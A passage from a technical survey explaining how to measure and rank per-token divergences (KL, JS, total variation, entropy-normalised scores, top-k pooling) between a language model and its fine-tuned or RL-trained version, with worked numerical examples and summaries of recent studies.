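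The second position is the start of a reply to a borderline request. The first model has a 0.7 probability of starting to comply and a 0.3 probability of starting to refuse. For the second model, these probabilities are reversed.

In the third case, any of four connecting words would fit, say "so", "then", "thus" or "hence". The first model assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second assigns them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

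| Position | KL | JS | Total variation | Top tokens differ? | Rank of one model's top token in the other's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 3.74 | 0.595 | 0.96 | Yes | 2 |
| Comply or refuse | 0.339 | 0.082 | 0.40 | Yes | 2 |
| Loose wording | 0.456 | 0.106 | 0.40 | Yes | 4 |

(Since each pair of distributions is a mirror image, KL is the same in both directions.)

The change in dollar signs scores by far the highest on all three divergences. *Sparse but Critical* marks positions with JS above 0.1 as high-divergence, and this cut-off would also keep the change of wording but drop the change in refusals. Hardly anyone would notice the changes in dollar signs or wording, but if a hundred people sent the borderline request, the first model would start to help about 70 of them and the second about 30.

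KL and JS rank the wording example above the refusal example because they respond to ratios, and the largest ratio is 4 to 1 in the wording example and 7 to 3 in the refusal example. Total variation is equal for the two because the same share of probability moves in both. Top-token disagreement gives the same result at all three positions. Under Lin and colleagues' categories, only the wording change counts as shifted, while the formatting change, where a token's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.02, counts as marginal.

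None of these measures ranks the refusal position above the wording position, and another formula of the same kind is unlikely to help, because the probabilities contain no information about what the tokens mean. Grouping tokens by meaning before measuring would help. If all four connecting words count as one option, both models give that option a probability of 1 and the divergence at the wording position is zero, while the refusal position keeps its KL of 0.339. However, someone has to decide how to group the tokens, and Fu and colleagues used a third model for a comparable judgment. A lower cut-off, such as 0.05, would also keep the refusal position, along with many more positions where only the wording differs.

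### Which model comes first

For most pairs of distributions, KL depends on the order of the models. Suppose that a model begins a certain reply politely with probability 0.999 and with an insult with probability 0.001. After fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Call the original distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.8}+0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.2}=0.217$$

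$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.999}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.001}=0.882$$

The insult is 200 times as likely under the new model. With the original model first, that ratio gets a weight of only 0.001, and nearly all of the 0.217 comes from the polite opening's fall from 0.999 to 0.8. With the new model first, the ratio gets a weight of 0.2 and contributes 1.06. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore flag this position only with the new model first.

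A researcher should therefore put the fine-tuned model first to find behaviour that fine-tuning added, and the original model first to find behaviour that it removed. Once the probabilities are available, computing both orders takes almost no extra time.

The other measures miss the change in this example. Both models have the same top token, so its rank is 1 and Lin and colleagues would call the position unshifted. JS is 0.072, below the 0.1 cut-off, even though one reply in five now opens with an insult.

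All of these measures are close to zero when the affected token is rare in both models. If the insult's probability had risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL would be only 0.006, even with the new model as the first argument. The change in the token's logit, which Kocher and colleagues use, would be large.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng et al., 2026) computes KL in both directions and also averages the two. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.) In the insult example, the average is 0.549. Averaging removes the need to choose a direction, but the result doesn't show which direction produced the large number.

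Their main complaint about KL is that it gives the size of a disagreement at a position without showing which model favours the token in the text. They prefer the signed gap in logprobs, which is the trained model's logprob for that token minus the base model's. In the shop example, the gap (A minus B) is +3.22 if the text has "Sadly" and −1.04 if it has "No".

Huang, Meng and colleagues had three trained models and their base models answer problems from AIME 2024, then plotted the KL divergence and the signed gap for every token. The KL histograms looked nearly the same whichever model had written the answers. The signed gaps had a long positive tail in the trained models' text and a long negative tail in the base models' text.

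Some of that contrast is built into the definition. The signed gap averages to KL(trained ‖ base) over tokens sampled from the trained model, which cannot be negative. It averages to −KL(base ‖ trained) over tokens sampled from the base model, which cannot be positive. Any two models that differ would show a similar pattern, so the two tails provide little evidence about this kind of training in particular. The sign is still useful for reading a single position, but like any comparison of one token's likelihoods, it can miss a disagreement about the other tokens.

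### Why some researchers prefer JS

The Qwen Pilot Team gives three reasons in *Sparse but Critical* for using JS instead of KL. The first is that JS is symmetric, so nobody has to decide which model comes first.

The second advantage of JS is that it has a maximum, which keeps a few extreme positions from dominating an average. If the two models' probabilities at the formatting position were 0.9999 and 0.0001, its KL would rise from 3.74 to 9.21, and that total would equal 27 refusal positions combined. Its JS would rise only from 0.595 to 0.692, a total equal to about eight refusal positions.

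The third reason is that JS stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other might write. This rarely happens with complete distributions, because softmax gives every token at least a little probability. But researchers often lack the memory to keep the whole distribution, and the Qwen Pilot Team mostly compares distributions that it has deliberately shortened with top-p truncation. Like the sampling limit described earlier, this keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, then rescales their probabilities.

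Truncation can change the scores greatly. With $p=0.7$, the value Huang, Meng and colleagues use when sampling answers, the first model keeps only "comply" at the refusal position and the second keeps only "refuse". At the wording position, one keeps "so" and "then" and the other keeps "thus" and "hence". The truncated distributions share no token at any of the three positions, so KL is infinite and JS is 0.693 at all of them. With $p=0.95$, JS returns to 0.082 at the refusal position and 0.106 at the wording position, because both models keep all their tokens there.

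Truncating is reasonable because a token the sampler will never choose cannot affect what a user sees. The Qwen Pilot Team also checked that its main result, that most positions hardly change, held for other values of $p$ and for estimates of the full distributions. But a cut-off such as 0.1 is hard to interpret unless the truncation is stated with it.

The KLs at single positions add up to the KL over complete answers, as described earlier, but the JS values at single positions do not add up to the JS over complete answers. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* shows that the sum works only with a skewed version of JS, which weights the two models by the probability each assigns to the text so far instead of weighting them equally. After "Sadly", to which A gave 0.50 and B 0.02, the weights would be 0.96 and 0.04. Ordinary JS is still fine for ranking positions.

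### When only the written token has a probability

Sometimes a researcher has only the two models' logprobs for the token in the text. If the first model sampled that token, its logprob minus the second model's is an unbiased estimate of KL(first‖second). This means the estimate is correct on average, though a single one can be far off. At the refusal position, the difference is +0.847 when the first model complies, which happens 70% of the time, and −0.847 when it refuses. The average is 0.339, which is the correct KL, but neither value is close to it.

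In a training experiment, *Sparse but Critical* uses a steadier estimator, which it credits to a 2020 post by John Schulman. With $r$ as the second model's probability for the token divided by the first's, the estimate is

$$r-\ln r-1$$

This estimate is never negative. At the refusal position it is 0.276 if the model complies and 0.486 if it refuses, and the probability-weighted average is again 0.339. The Qwen Pilot Team chose it to save computation and warns that estimates from sampled tokens may miss the full structure of the distributions. The errors largely cancel over thousands of positions, but not at a single position, which may rank high or low depending on which token the model drew.

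### Working from top-k lists

More often, a researcher has the $k$ likeliest tokens from each model, and the two lists only partly overlap. For $k=3$, suppose they are:

| | First | Second | Third | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a 0.60 | b 0.25 | c 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Q | b 0.50 | a 0.30 | d 0.12 | 0.08 |

Top-token disagreement is still exact because it needs only the first entry of each list. Rank is exact for listed tokens, but the researcher knows only that c ranks fourth or lower in Q. The divergences can't be computed exactly, because Q's probability for c could be anything up to 0.08. Entering zero would make KL infinite, and entering the lowest listed value, 0.12, would bring Q's total probability to 1.04.

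Much of the recent work on this problem comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" model to match a large "teacher". To save storage, researchers often keep only part of the teacher's distribution. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes two standard ways to treat the rest. Researchers either drop it and rescale the kept probabilities to sum to 1, or pool it into a single extra category.

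To pool these lists, keep the tokens that appear on both, a and b, and put everything else into "other". P's "other" is 0.15 and Q's is 0.20:

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.30}+0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.50}+0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.20}=0.199$$

The drop-and-rescale method divides each model's probabilities for a and b by their sum. P becomes 0.706 and 0.294, Q becomes 0.375 and 0.625, and KL is 0.225.

The two numbers are close here, but only the pooled one comes with a guarantee: the true KL is never lower. The reason is that KL splits into three parts. Write $S$ for the shared tokens and $O$ for "other", $P(S)$ for the total probability that $P$ gives the shared tokens, and $P_S$ for $P$ rescaled to those tokens alone:

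$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\underbrace{P(S)\ln\frac{P(S)}{Q(S)}+P(O)\ln\frac{P(O)}{Q(O)}}_{\text{how much is in each group}}+\underbrace{P(S)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,Q_S)}_{\text{shape within }S}+\underbrace{P(O)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_O\,\|\,Q_O)}_{\text{shape within }O}$$

In the example, the first part is 0.008 and the second is 0.85 × 0.225, or 0.191, which add up to the pooled value of 0.199. The third part depends on how the models divide "other" among individual tokens, which the lists don't show. It cannot be negative, so the pooled value is a lower bound on the full KL. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same split for distillation and drops the third part because the teacher's logits outside the list are unavailable. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) proves the bound for KL with the student first. Pooled JS and pooled total variation are also lower bounds,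 because merging tokens can reduce these measures but not increase them.

Rescaling keeps only the divergence within $S$ and drops its weight, so the result can be higher than the true KL. If P's missing 0.05 all belonged to d and Q's missing 0.08 all belonged to c, the true KL would be 0.221, slightly below the rescaled value of 0.225.

KL computed on the rescaled probabilities can also be far too low. Suppose P gives two shared tokens 0.6 and 0.3, while Q gives them 0.2 and 0.1 and spreads its other 0.7 over many tokens. After rescaling, both models give the shared tokens two thirds and one third, so KL is zero. Pooling all the other tokens into one outcome instead gives a KL of 0.794.

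Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that the rescaled divergence depends only on the relative odds of the tokens kept. Training on it therefore gives the student no direct signal about how much probability to leave for all other tokens.

Huang and Wei observed this when training with the teacher's top 16 tokens. The student's probability outside the list rose steadily in all three pairs of models. In one pair, as that probability rose from near zero to about 0.7, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from above 70% to below 20%. Adding a pooled "tail token" kept the probability low, and final accuracy on the same benchmark was 77.9%, compared with 68.8% for rescaling. Khanbayov and Kurban also found the effect, but in their runs it mattered less than the choice of teacher and student, so its size varies with the setup. A rescaled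 score used to compare two finished models may therefore hardly reflect such a student's drift from its teacher.

Rescaling also occurs in comparisons of finished models. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) takes the ten highest logits that a fine-tuned model gives for the first token of its answer, rescales, and computes the KL from the pre-trained model. Its stated reason is to keep irrelevant words from distorting the result. This is reasonable for comparing how the two models order a few plausible answers. But the score would be zero if fine-tuning moved probability from the rest of the vocabulary onto those ten tokens without changing their relative odds.

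### What the unseen tail can hold

The pooled value may be much too low, because tokens outside the lists can have very large log-ratios. Almost all tokens in a vocabulary have tiny probabilities at any given position. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a thousand and the other gives it one in a billion, neither list will contain the token, even though the ratio is a million to one.

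The lists above are consistent with the true KL of 0.221 in the case just described. Suppose instead that Q gives c a probability of one in a million and puts its remaining 0.08 on tokens that have almost no probability under P, with P unchanged. The lists would look the same, but c alone would contribute 0.10 × ln 100,000, or 1.15, and the true KL would be 1.35. KL grows without limit as Q's probability for c approaches zero.

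A small "other" category makes a large contribution to the KL less likely but does not rule it out. The contribution is P's probability for "other" multiplied by the divergence within it, which is limited only by the probability ratios. With a weight of 0.05 and a divergence of 10, "other" would add 0.5, more than the whole KL of the refusal position. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its single category for all unlisted tokens.

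JS and total variation are safer here because pooling can hide only a limited amount of divergence. The true total variation can exceed the pooled value by at most the smaller of the two "other" probabilities, so in the example it lies between 0.30 and 0.45. The true JS can exceed the pooled value by at most the average of the two "other" probabilities times ln 2. The pooled JS is 0.049, and the true value could be as high as 0.168, so three tokens per model are too few to tell whether this position passes a JS cut-off of 0.1. If longer lists reduced "other" to 0.01 in both models, the pooled JS would be at most 0.007 too low.

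Saving the size of "other" with every score is useful because that size varies by position. The twenty logprobs that Kempf and colleagues used may cover nearly all the probability where the models are confident, but they may leave out much of it where many words would fit. The five logprobs that some services return will leave out more.

Anyone who can run both models can do better by looking up both models' probabilities for every token on either list. Sun and colleagues combine two models' candidates in this way before pooling the remainder. In the example, c and d would become separate entries, and "other" would shrink to at most 0.05 in P and 0.08 in Q. Sun and colleagues could retrieve only the teacher's top 256 tokens and the token in the text, so they set the teacher's probability to zero for any other candidate, which overstates the teacher's "other" probability. The zeros work for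 their training target, but in a KL with the teacher second, they would make the score infinite. In that case, the missing tokens should go into "other" for both models.

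## Normalising scores and selecting positions

In the previous section's examples, KL was higher for a choice between connecting words than for a choice between complying and refusing. Real comparisons contain many positions like the connecting words, because two models' predictions tend to differ most where they are uncertain. Sorting positions by raw divergence may therefore produce a list whose top entries are mostly places where several words would do equally well.

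### How closely uncertainty and disagreement go together

The rule in *Nudging*, described earlier, relies on this link by using the base model's uncertainty to find positions that Lin and colleagues would call shifted. In the paper's main example, Llama-2-70b-chat wrote answers to school mathematics problems, and its base model scored them. Where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time.

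Arithmetic explains some of this. If no token reaches a probability of 0.1, at least eleven tokens share the total, and a small shift in their probabilities can change which one is most likely.

Fu and colleagues found the same tendency in their DeepSeek models. The small model's entropy was on average 3.8 times as high where the two models diverged as it was elsewhere. The models also diverged more often on tokens that were rare in the study's data.

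*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the entropy of Qwen3-4B-Base predicts the KL between it and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 60 AIME problems, and the researchers marked the 10% of positions with the highest KL. The base model's entropy was higher at a randomly chosen marked position than at a randomly chosen unmarked one about 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A position's distance along the answer predicted high KL only slightly better than chance (55% to 57%).

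The positions with the highest KL between the two models are mostly places where the base model was already unsure of the next token.

The strength of the link depends on the definition of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also tried marking the positions where the trained model's logprob for the written token was lowest relative to the base model's. On a separate set of 1,324 problems, the best single predictor reached 63% with these marks, while entropy reached 95% with the KL marks. They attribute the lower figure to noise in the single-token definition.

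Another definition, which marked positions where the trained model's top token differed from the token the base model had sampled, gave 99.3%, a figure the paper describes as misleading. Even if the two models' distributions are identical, this definition records a disagreement whenever the base model samples a token other than its most likely one.

### Dividing by entropy

Kempf and colleagues correct for uncertainty by dividing the KL at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies:

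$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{H(P)+H(Q)}$$

At the three worked positions, this gives:

| Position | KL | Sum of entropies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 3.74 | 0.196 | 19.1 |
| Comply or refuse | 0.339 | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| Loose wording | 0.456 | 2.56 | 0.18 |

The refusal position now ranks above the wording position, which it did not do under any of the raw measures. This is only because the example had four connecting words and two ways to answer the request. If the only connecting words had been "so" and "thus", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in one model and 0.3 and 0.7 in the other, the wording position would have scored 0.28, the same as the refusal position. The division adjusts for how widely the models spread their probability, but not for what the tokens mean.

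It also widens the formatting position's lead over the refusal position, from a KL 11 times as high to a score 69 times as high. Models' formatting is often highly predictable, so a change in it produces the kind of confident disagreement that raises this score. Kempf and colleagues found mostly formatting differences.

The score has no unit. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies KL and entropy by the same factor, so their quotient stays the same, whereas a cut-off for raw KL means something different in each base.

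Entropies calculated from only twenty tokens per model will usually be too low where many words would fit, so the division may correct too little at those positions.

### When both models are nearly certain

Suppose one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the other gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The models nearly agree, and KL is only 0.007. But their entropies add up to 0.064, so the score is 0.11. The KL at the loose-wording position is 68 times as large, but the score there is less than twice as large.

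With the models in the opposite order, the near-agreement scores 0.22 and ranks above the loose wording. If the first model gives the unlikely token a probability of one in ten thousand and the second gives it one in a million, KL is only 0.0004, but the score is 0.35, higher than that of the refusal position. As a token becomes rarer, KL and entropy shrink at roughly the same rate, so their ratio stays about the same. Rounding errors alone can produce a KL that small.

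Two simple remedies can be inferred from this arithmetic, though neither is part of Kempf and colleagues' method. One is to require a minimum KL, say 0.05, before calculating the score, which removes the near-agreement and keeps the other three positions. Comparing each model with itself measures the noise and so shows how low the minimum could be, but a minimum at that level may be too lenient. In the earlier illustration, nearly all the noise was below 0.001, and a minimum of 0.001 would have let the near-agreement through.

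The other remedy is to add a constant to the denominator. With 0.5 added, the near-agreement falls to 0.01, the loose wording scores 0.15 and the refusal 0.20. The constant also limits the score to twice the KL, so two almost certain models can't produce a score in the thousands. Without it, formatting probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001 would give a score of about 4,500. However, adding a constant makes the score depend on the base of the logarithm again. The choice of constant is also arbitrary, so it makes sense to try several and see which positions stay near the top.

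Both remedies can hide rare behaviour. An auditor would want to know if an insult went from one reply in a thousand to one in a hundred, but its probabilities would be the same as those in the near-agreement case. A search for rare changes needs a different method, such as comparing logits.

### Multiplying by confidence

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, combine divergence and certainty by multiplication. They were choosing which tokens a small student model should learn from as it imitates a larger teacher, and they wanted to find tokens where the student is confident and the teacher disagrees. Their score for such tokens is

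$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})\times(1-\hat h)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the student's entropy, rescaled so that the lowest value in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1. The top 2% of entropies are capped before rescaling so that a few extreme values don't squeeze the rest together. The teacher's entropy is ignored because it was low almost everywhere.

The multiplier is never above 1, so it can lower a KL but cannot inflate a tiny one. If the capped entropies in a batch ran from 0 to 2, the four positions would compare like this:

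| Position | Entropy in the denominator | The same with 0.5 added | KL times confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 19.1 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Comply or refuse | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Loose wording | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Near-agreement | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

All three scores rank the positions in the same order, but only the first gives the position where the models nearly agree a score close to those of the other positions. A drawback of the multiplication is that $\hat h$ depends on the batch, so the same position can score differently in different batches.

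Two of Xu and colleagues' examples have almost the same KL. In the first, a problem about a multiple $k$ of a cosine, the student gave a probability of 99.8% to repeating the letter "k", while the teacher's most likely token was the number 2. The student's entropy was 0.02 and the KL was 5.27. In the second, someone has copied a sequence of numbers with one term wrong. The student put more probability on calling the term "off", and the teacher on "written" or "increased". The student's entropy was 1.82 and the KL was 5.31. Raw KL ranks the second example slightly higher, but dividing by both entropies would give about 4 for the first and less than 2 for the second, going by the probabilities they list.

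A confident disagreement does not show which model is right, or even that the mistake is at that position. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the student is adding 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4. After "19" it gave the digit 0 a probability of 91%, while the teacher rated 6 more likely. The correct sum is 200, so the student had already gone wrong by the time it wrote "19", and neither digit could make the answer correct. Xu and colleagues nevertheless present this as the teacher correcting an arithmetic error.

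In a test of the score, a student trained on only 10% of the tokens solved 76.1% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, when the tokens were chosen by divergence and confidence together, and 74.3% when they were chosen by divergence alone. The gap was similar on two years of AIME problems. But the combined score used KL with the teacher first and the plain ranking used KL with the student first, so the direction of the KL may explain some of the gain.

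### Whether to push uncertain positions down the list

In *TIP*, however, Xu and colleagues also tested a score that favours uncertain positions, since it is high when either the student's entropy or the divergence is high. With 20% of the tokens, this score reached 77.6% on MATH-500, compared with 75.7% for confident disagreements alone. Confident disagreements alone did better on a travel-planning benchmark, with 12.6% against 12.1% for one teacher and 13.6% against 12.6% for a larger one.

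*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) gives a reason why uncertain positions can be valuable. A good number of them hold tokens that plan the next step of a solution rather than carry it out, and these matter more than a choice between "so" and "thus". Planning tokens made up 1.89% of all tokens, but 15.75% of the 1% where the base model had the highest entropy and 14.13% of the 1% where the models disagreed most. The similarity of the last two shares fits the link between uncertainty and disagreement.

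Whether to normalise therefore depends on the purpose. Normalising should help an auditor looking for settled habits that one model has and the other lacks, because it ranks uncertain positions lower. But it may discard some of the decisions that matter most to an engineer who wants better answers. Producing both rankings takes almost no extra computation, and if a position is high in only one of them, the reason must be the models' certainty.

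### Other ways to adjust the scores

Other researchers adjust for differences they consider irrelevant. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* rescales probabilities over the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens to reduce the effect of filler words such as "the" and "a", which the base models favoured and fine-tuning made less likely. Suppose a base model gives "the" a probability of 0.60, "Paris" 0.32 and "Lyon" 0.08, while the fine-tuned model gives "Paris" 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, and "the" is not among its ten most likely tokens. KL with the fine-tuned model first is 0.92, entirely because of the lost filler word, and rescaling reduces it to zero. This suits a researcher asking whether the model's knowledge has changed, but it would hide the relevant difference from someone studying the model's style.

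*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* uses the median KL per text, which suits an effect that runs through a whole message, such as a change of speaker. But a median hides isolated disagreements. If 95 of 100 positions have a KL of 0.001 and the other five have a KL of 4, the mean is 0.20 but the median is 0.001. Finding those five positions requires the individual values.

The same paper uses the user and system roles as a control pair, and the divergence between them is its baseline. In models that did not internally distinguish their own messages from others, the divergence involving the assistant role was typically 0.46 times this baseline, so presenting a text as the assistant's changed their predictions less than swapping the other two roles did. The raw KL alone would not have shown this. The method divides totals over 75 texts, so a near-zero value at a single position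 can't inflate the result.

That experiment compared a single model under different roles, so applying the idea to two models would be an extrapolation, though a promising one. The control could be a third model, made by fine-tuning the base model in the same way on unrelated, harmless text. Suppose that the audited model's KL from the base model is 0.339 at the refusal position and 0.456 at the wording position, as before, and that the control model's is 0.02 and 0.40. The ratios of audited to control KL are then 17 and 1.1. The control would show that almost any fine-tuning shifts the connecting words, while the shift in refusals is specific to the audited model. This is a better reason to rank the refusal position higher than the number of available words is. The method requires training another model, and it would still need a minimum KL because some denominators would again be very small.

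When two models have different tokenizers, even an average per token is hard to compare, because one model's tokens may be longer. Dividing by the number of bytes avoids this. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, had many models score the same 10,000 texts, which averaged 972 bytes. They needed only each model's total log-likelihood $\ln p(x)$ for each text $x$. For two models, their estimate amounts to half the variance of the gap between these totals:

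$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)\big]$$

This is converted to bits and divided by the average length in bytes. The median was 0.40 bits per byte between a base model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between random models of the same type, and 2.2 between random models of any type. These figures help to judge whether two models are unusually far apart overall, but they are a poor guide to noticeable differences in behaviour. Storing a model's weights in 8-bit form, which is meant to leave it working as before, produced a median of 0.44, slightly higher than the median for fine-tuning.

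The estimate comes from whole texts, so it cannot locate a position. One could instead take each stretch of text between shared token boundaries and divide its gap in logprobs by its length in bytes, but this would favour short words. A gap of 1.04 nats comes to 0.75 bits per byte for "No" and 0.15 for "shopkeeper". It is probably more useful to leave the gap undivided when finding positions and to divide by bytes only when averaging over longer passages.

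### Fixed cut-offs and ranked lists

If positions are selected by a fixed cut-off, the number selected can vary between answers and be used as a measurement. This would be impossible if the ten highest-scoring positions were taken from every answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the number to estimate whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The method counts the positions where the JS divergence between two models exceeds a cut-off, and assigns a confidence that falls linearly from 0.95 for no such positions to 0.05 for ten or more. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the count rose, though answer length may account for part of the pattern, because a longer answer has more chances to exceed the cut-off.

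Li, Liu and colleagues use a small validation set to set the cut-off separately for each family of models, because models disagree more in some families than in others. A cut-off such as 0.1 that worked for one pair of models may therefore select almost no positions for another pair, or far too many.

Selecting a fixed share of positions, such as the top 10% or the top 1%, adapts the cutoff to the pair of models and keeps the workload predictable. But this method selects positions even when a researcher compares a model with itself, so it is worth checking that the selected scores are well above those from a self-comparison before interpreting them.

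Selecting every position where the two models' top tokens differ requires no cut-off. Zhang and colleagues used this rule in their main experiments, where it selected about 4% of positions, or about 250 per answer. The rule doesn't rank these positions by importance or distinguish a near-tie from a complete reversal. It also selects positions where the two tokens differ but represent the same text, so a reader would see no difference. In a sample of 38 answers, this was true of 373 of the 9,472 selected positions (4%). Comparing the tokens as text removes these cases.

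A short ranked list is usually more practical for reading. Kempf and colleagues took the highest-scoring positions across all responses. This finds the strongest disagreements wherever they occur, but a few kinds of prompt can fill the list. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain mathematics, with four formulas each, and every formula begins with a formatting disagreement that scores 19. These disagreements would take the first 200 places, and the refusal position, which scores 0.28, could rank no higher than 201st.

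Taking only the highest-scoring position from each answer would reduce the 200 positions to 50. It would also include weak disagreements from answers on which the models hardly differ, and it could drop a refusal because a formula in the same answer scores higher. A limit of two or three positions per answer, with a minimum score, is a reasonable compromise.

### Removing repeated differences

Limiting the number of positions selected per answer does not eliminate repetition, because the same formatting habit appears in many answers. Two of the three example positions that Kempf and colleagues print have the same fork token, the double hash sign that begins a heading.

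A simple remedy is to group positions by the pair of top tokens, one from each model. For example, all positions where one model prefers a single dollar sign and the other a double one form one group. The researcher reads two or three examples from each group and records the group's size, which shows how widespread the difference is. If the groups are sorted by their highest score, rarer differences can appear near the top.

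Grouping positions by token pair is crude. One habit can appear under several pairs, for instance when a model replaces headings sometimes with bold text and sometimes with a plain sentence. A single pair can also cover unrelated differences. "Yes" against "No" might be a change in medical advice in one answer and a change in a legal opinion in another, so two or three examples are too few for a large group of common words.

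Grouping by meaning takes more work. To compare whole responses, Kempf and colleagues use a language model to describe the differences within each pair. They then convert the descriptions to vectors, cluster the similar ones, and summarise each cluster in one sentence. One could apply the same steps to the short continuations sampled at each selected position. If the descriptions are accurate, the clustering would merge the different forms of one formatting habit and keep the medical and legal answers apart.

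## How many positions differ, and where

In published comparisons of a model before and after further training, the share of positions where the top token changes ranges from about 4% to over 20%. This share depends heavily on the kind of training, and the changes cluster in some parts of an answer.

### From base model to assistant

The earliest of these baselines is from 2023, when Lin and colleagues had chat models answer 1,000 varied requests, always taking the most likely token. They then sorted the positions by how highly the base model ranked the chat model's token. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the token was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions (unshifted), ranked second or third at 14.5% (marginal), and ranked lower at 7.8% (shifted).

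The paper also compares Llama-2 with Vicuna-7b, another model fine-tuned from it, and Mistral-7b with its Instruct version. It reports that 5–7% of positions are shifted in all three pairs, slightly less than the Llama-2 averages imply. Mostly the same tokens appear at shifted positions in each pair, including "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To".

Lin and colleagues concluded that this training mostly teaches the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. In an answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the breed's name, weight and length were all at unshifted positions. A second experiment supported this conclusion. Base models without this training scored about as well as some chat models when the prompt included three example answers and a fixed set of instructions.

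This conclusion needs caution because an unshifted position shows only how the base model would continue the chat model's text. When the base model predicts "Chihuahua", for example, its context already contains the chat model's opening, "Thank you for asking! The". Without that opening, a base model may repeat the question or invent new ones.

The style category is also very broad because it includes refusals. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while its base model, prompted with the example answers, suggested ten. A single token can also change whether an answer is correct. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7b-Instruct began with "No", while the prompted base model correctly answered "Yes".

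In each pair, the chat model received prompts in its official template, and the base model received them in a plain template with headings. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from the difference in formatting, particularly in the first few tokens of an answer.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works from the model's own attempts. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a problem and a program gives each a reward $R_i$, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

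$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers. A limit called a clip stops rewarding a token once its probability has grown by a certain factor since the model wrote the answers, and a KL penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting version.

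*Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by two such recipes. SimpleRL uses GRPO with fairly tight constraints. DAPO drops the KL penalty, skips problems on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and raises the upper clip so that a token's probability can grow by 28% per round instead of 20%. These gains compound. A token that gained the maximum every round would take 22 rounds to rise from a probability of 0.01 to above 0.5 under the 20% limit, and 16 under the 28% limit.

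On the trained models' answers to AIME 2024, JS divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions after SimpleRL and more than 83% after DAPO. DAPO raised the share of problems solved from about 8% to 45%, while SimpleRL raised it to 26%. Because the two recipes used different training data, the Qwen Pilot Team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice with DAPO, changing only the upper clip. Training with the smaller upper clip left more positions unchanged but produced larger changes at the most extreme positions. Changes were also sparse for a Mistral model, for a Qwen3 model trained much longer, and on graduate-level science questions.

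These percentages come from distributions truncated to the top 70% of probability, which hides some change. In the earlier example of the insult, truncation leaves both models with only the polite opening, and JS drops from 0.072 to exactly zero. The sparsity also holds without truncation, but computing JS on the full distributions probably won't give the same 83% and 98%.

Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek-R1's answers produced many more high-divergence positions, spread through the whole response. The team infers that fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes. This seems right, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the example answers came from another model with its own way of writing. Fine-tuning Qwen on its own correct answers might have changed much less.

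Newer figures use Lin and colleagues' categories. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, turned competitive programming problems into word problems in everyday language and used them to train models by both methods. They then compared each trained model with its starting point:

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
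| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The percentages in the first row are almost the same as those for Llama-2, but this is probably a coincidence because the settings are very different. Lin and colleagues started from models with no assistant training. All three starting models in *The Imitation Game* had already learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step, and the paper does not specify which one the table describes.

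The difference between the two rows also can't be attributed to the training method alone, because the table compares two complete recipes. Supervised fine-tuning used about 114,000 worked solutions and a learning rate five times as high, while GRPO used about 10,000 problems and a small KL penalty. The difference is in the same direction as in the Qwen Pilot Team's result, which is some reassurance.

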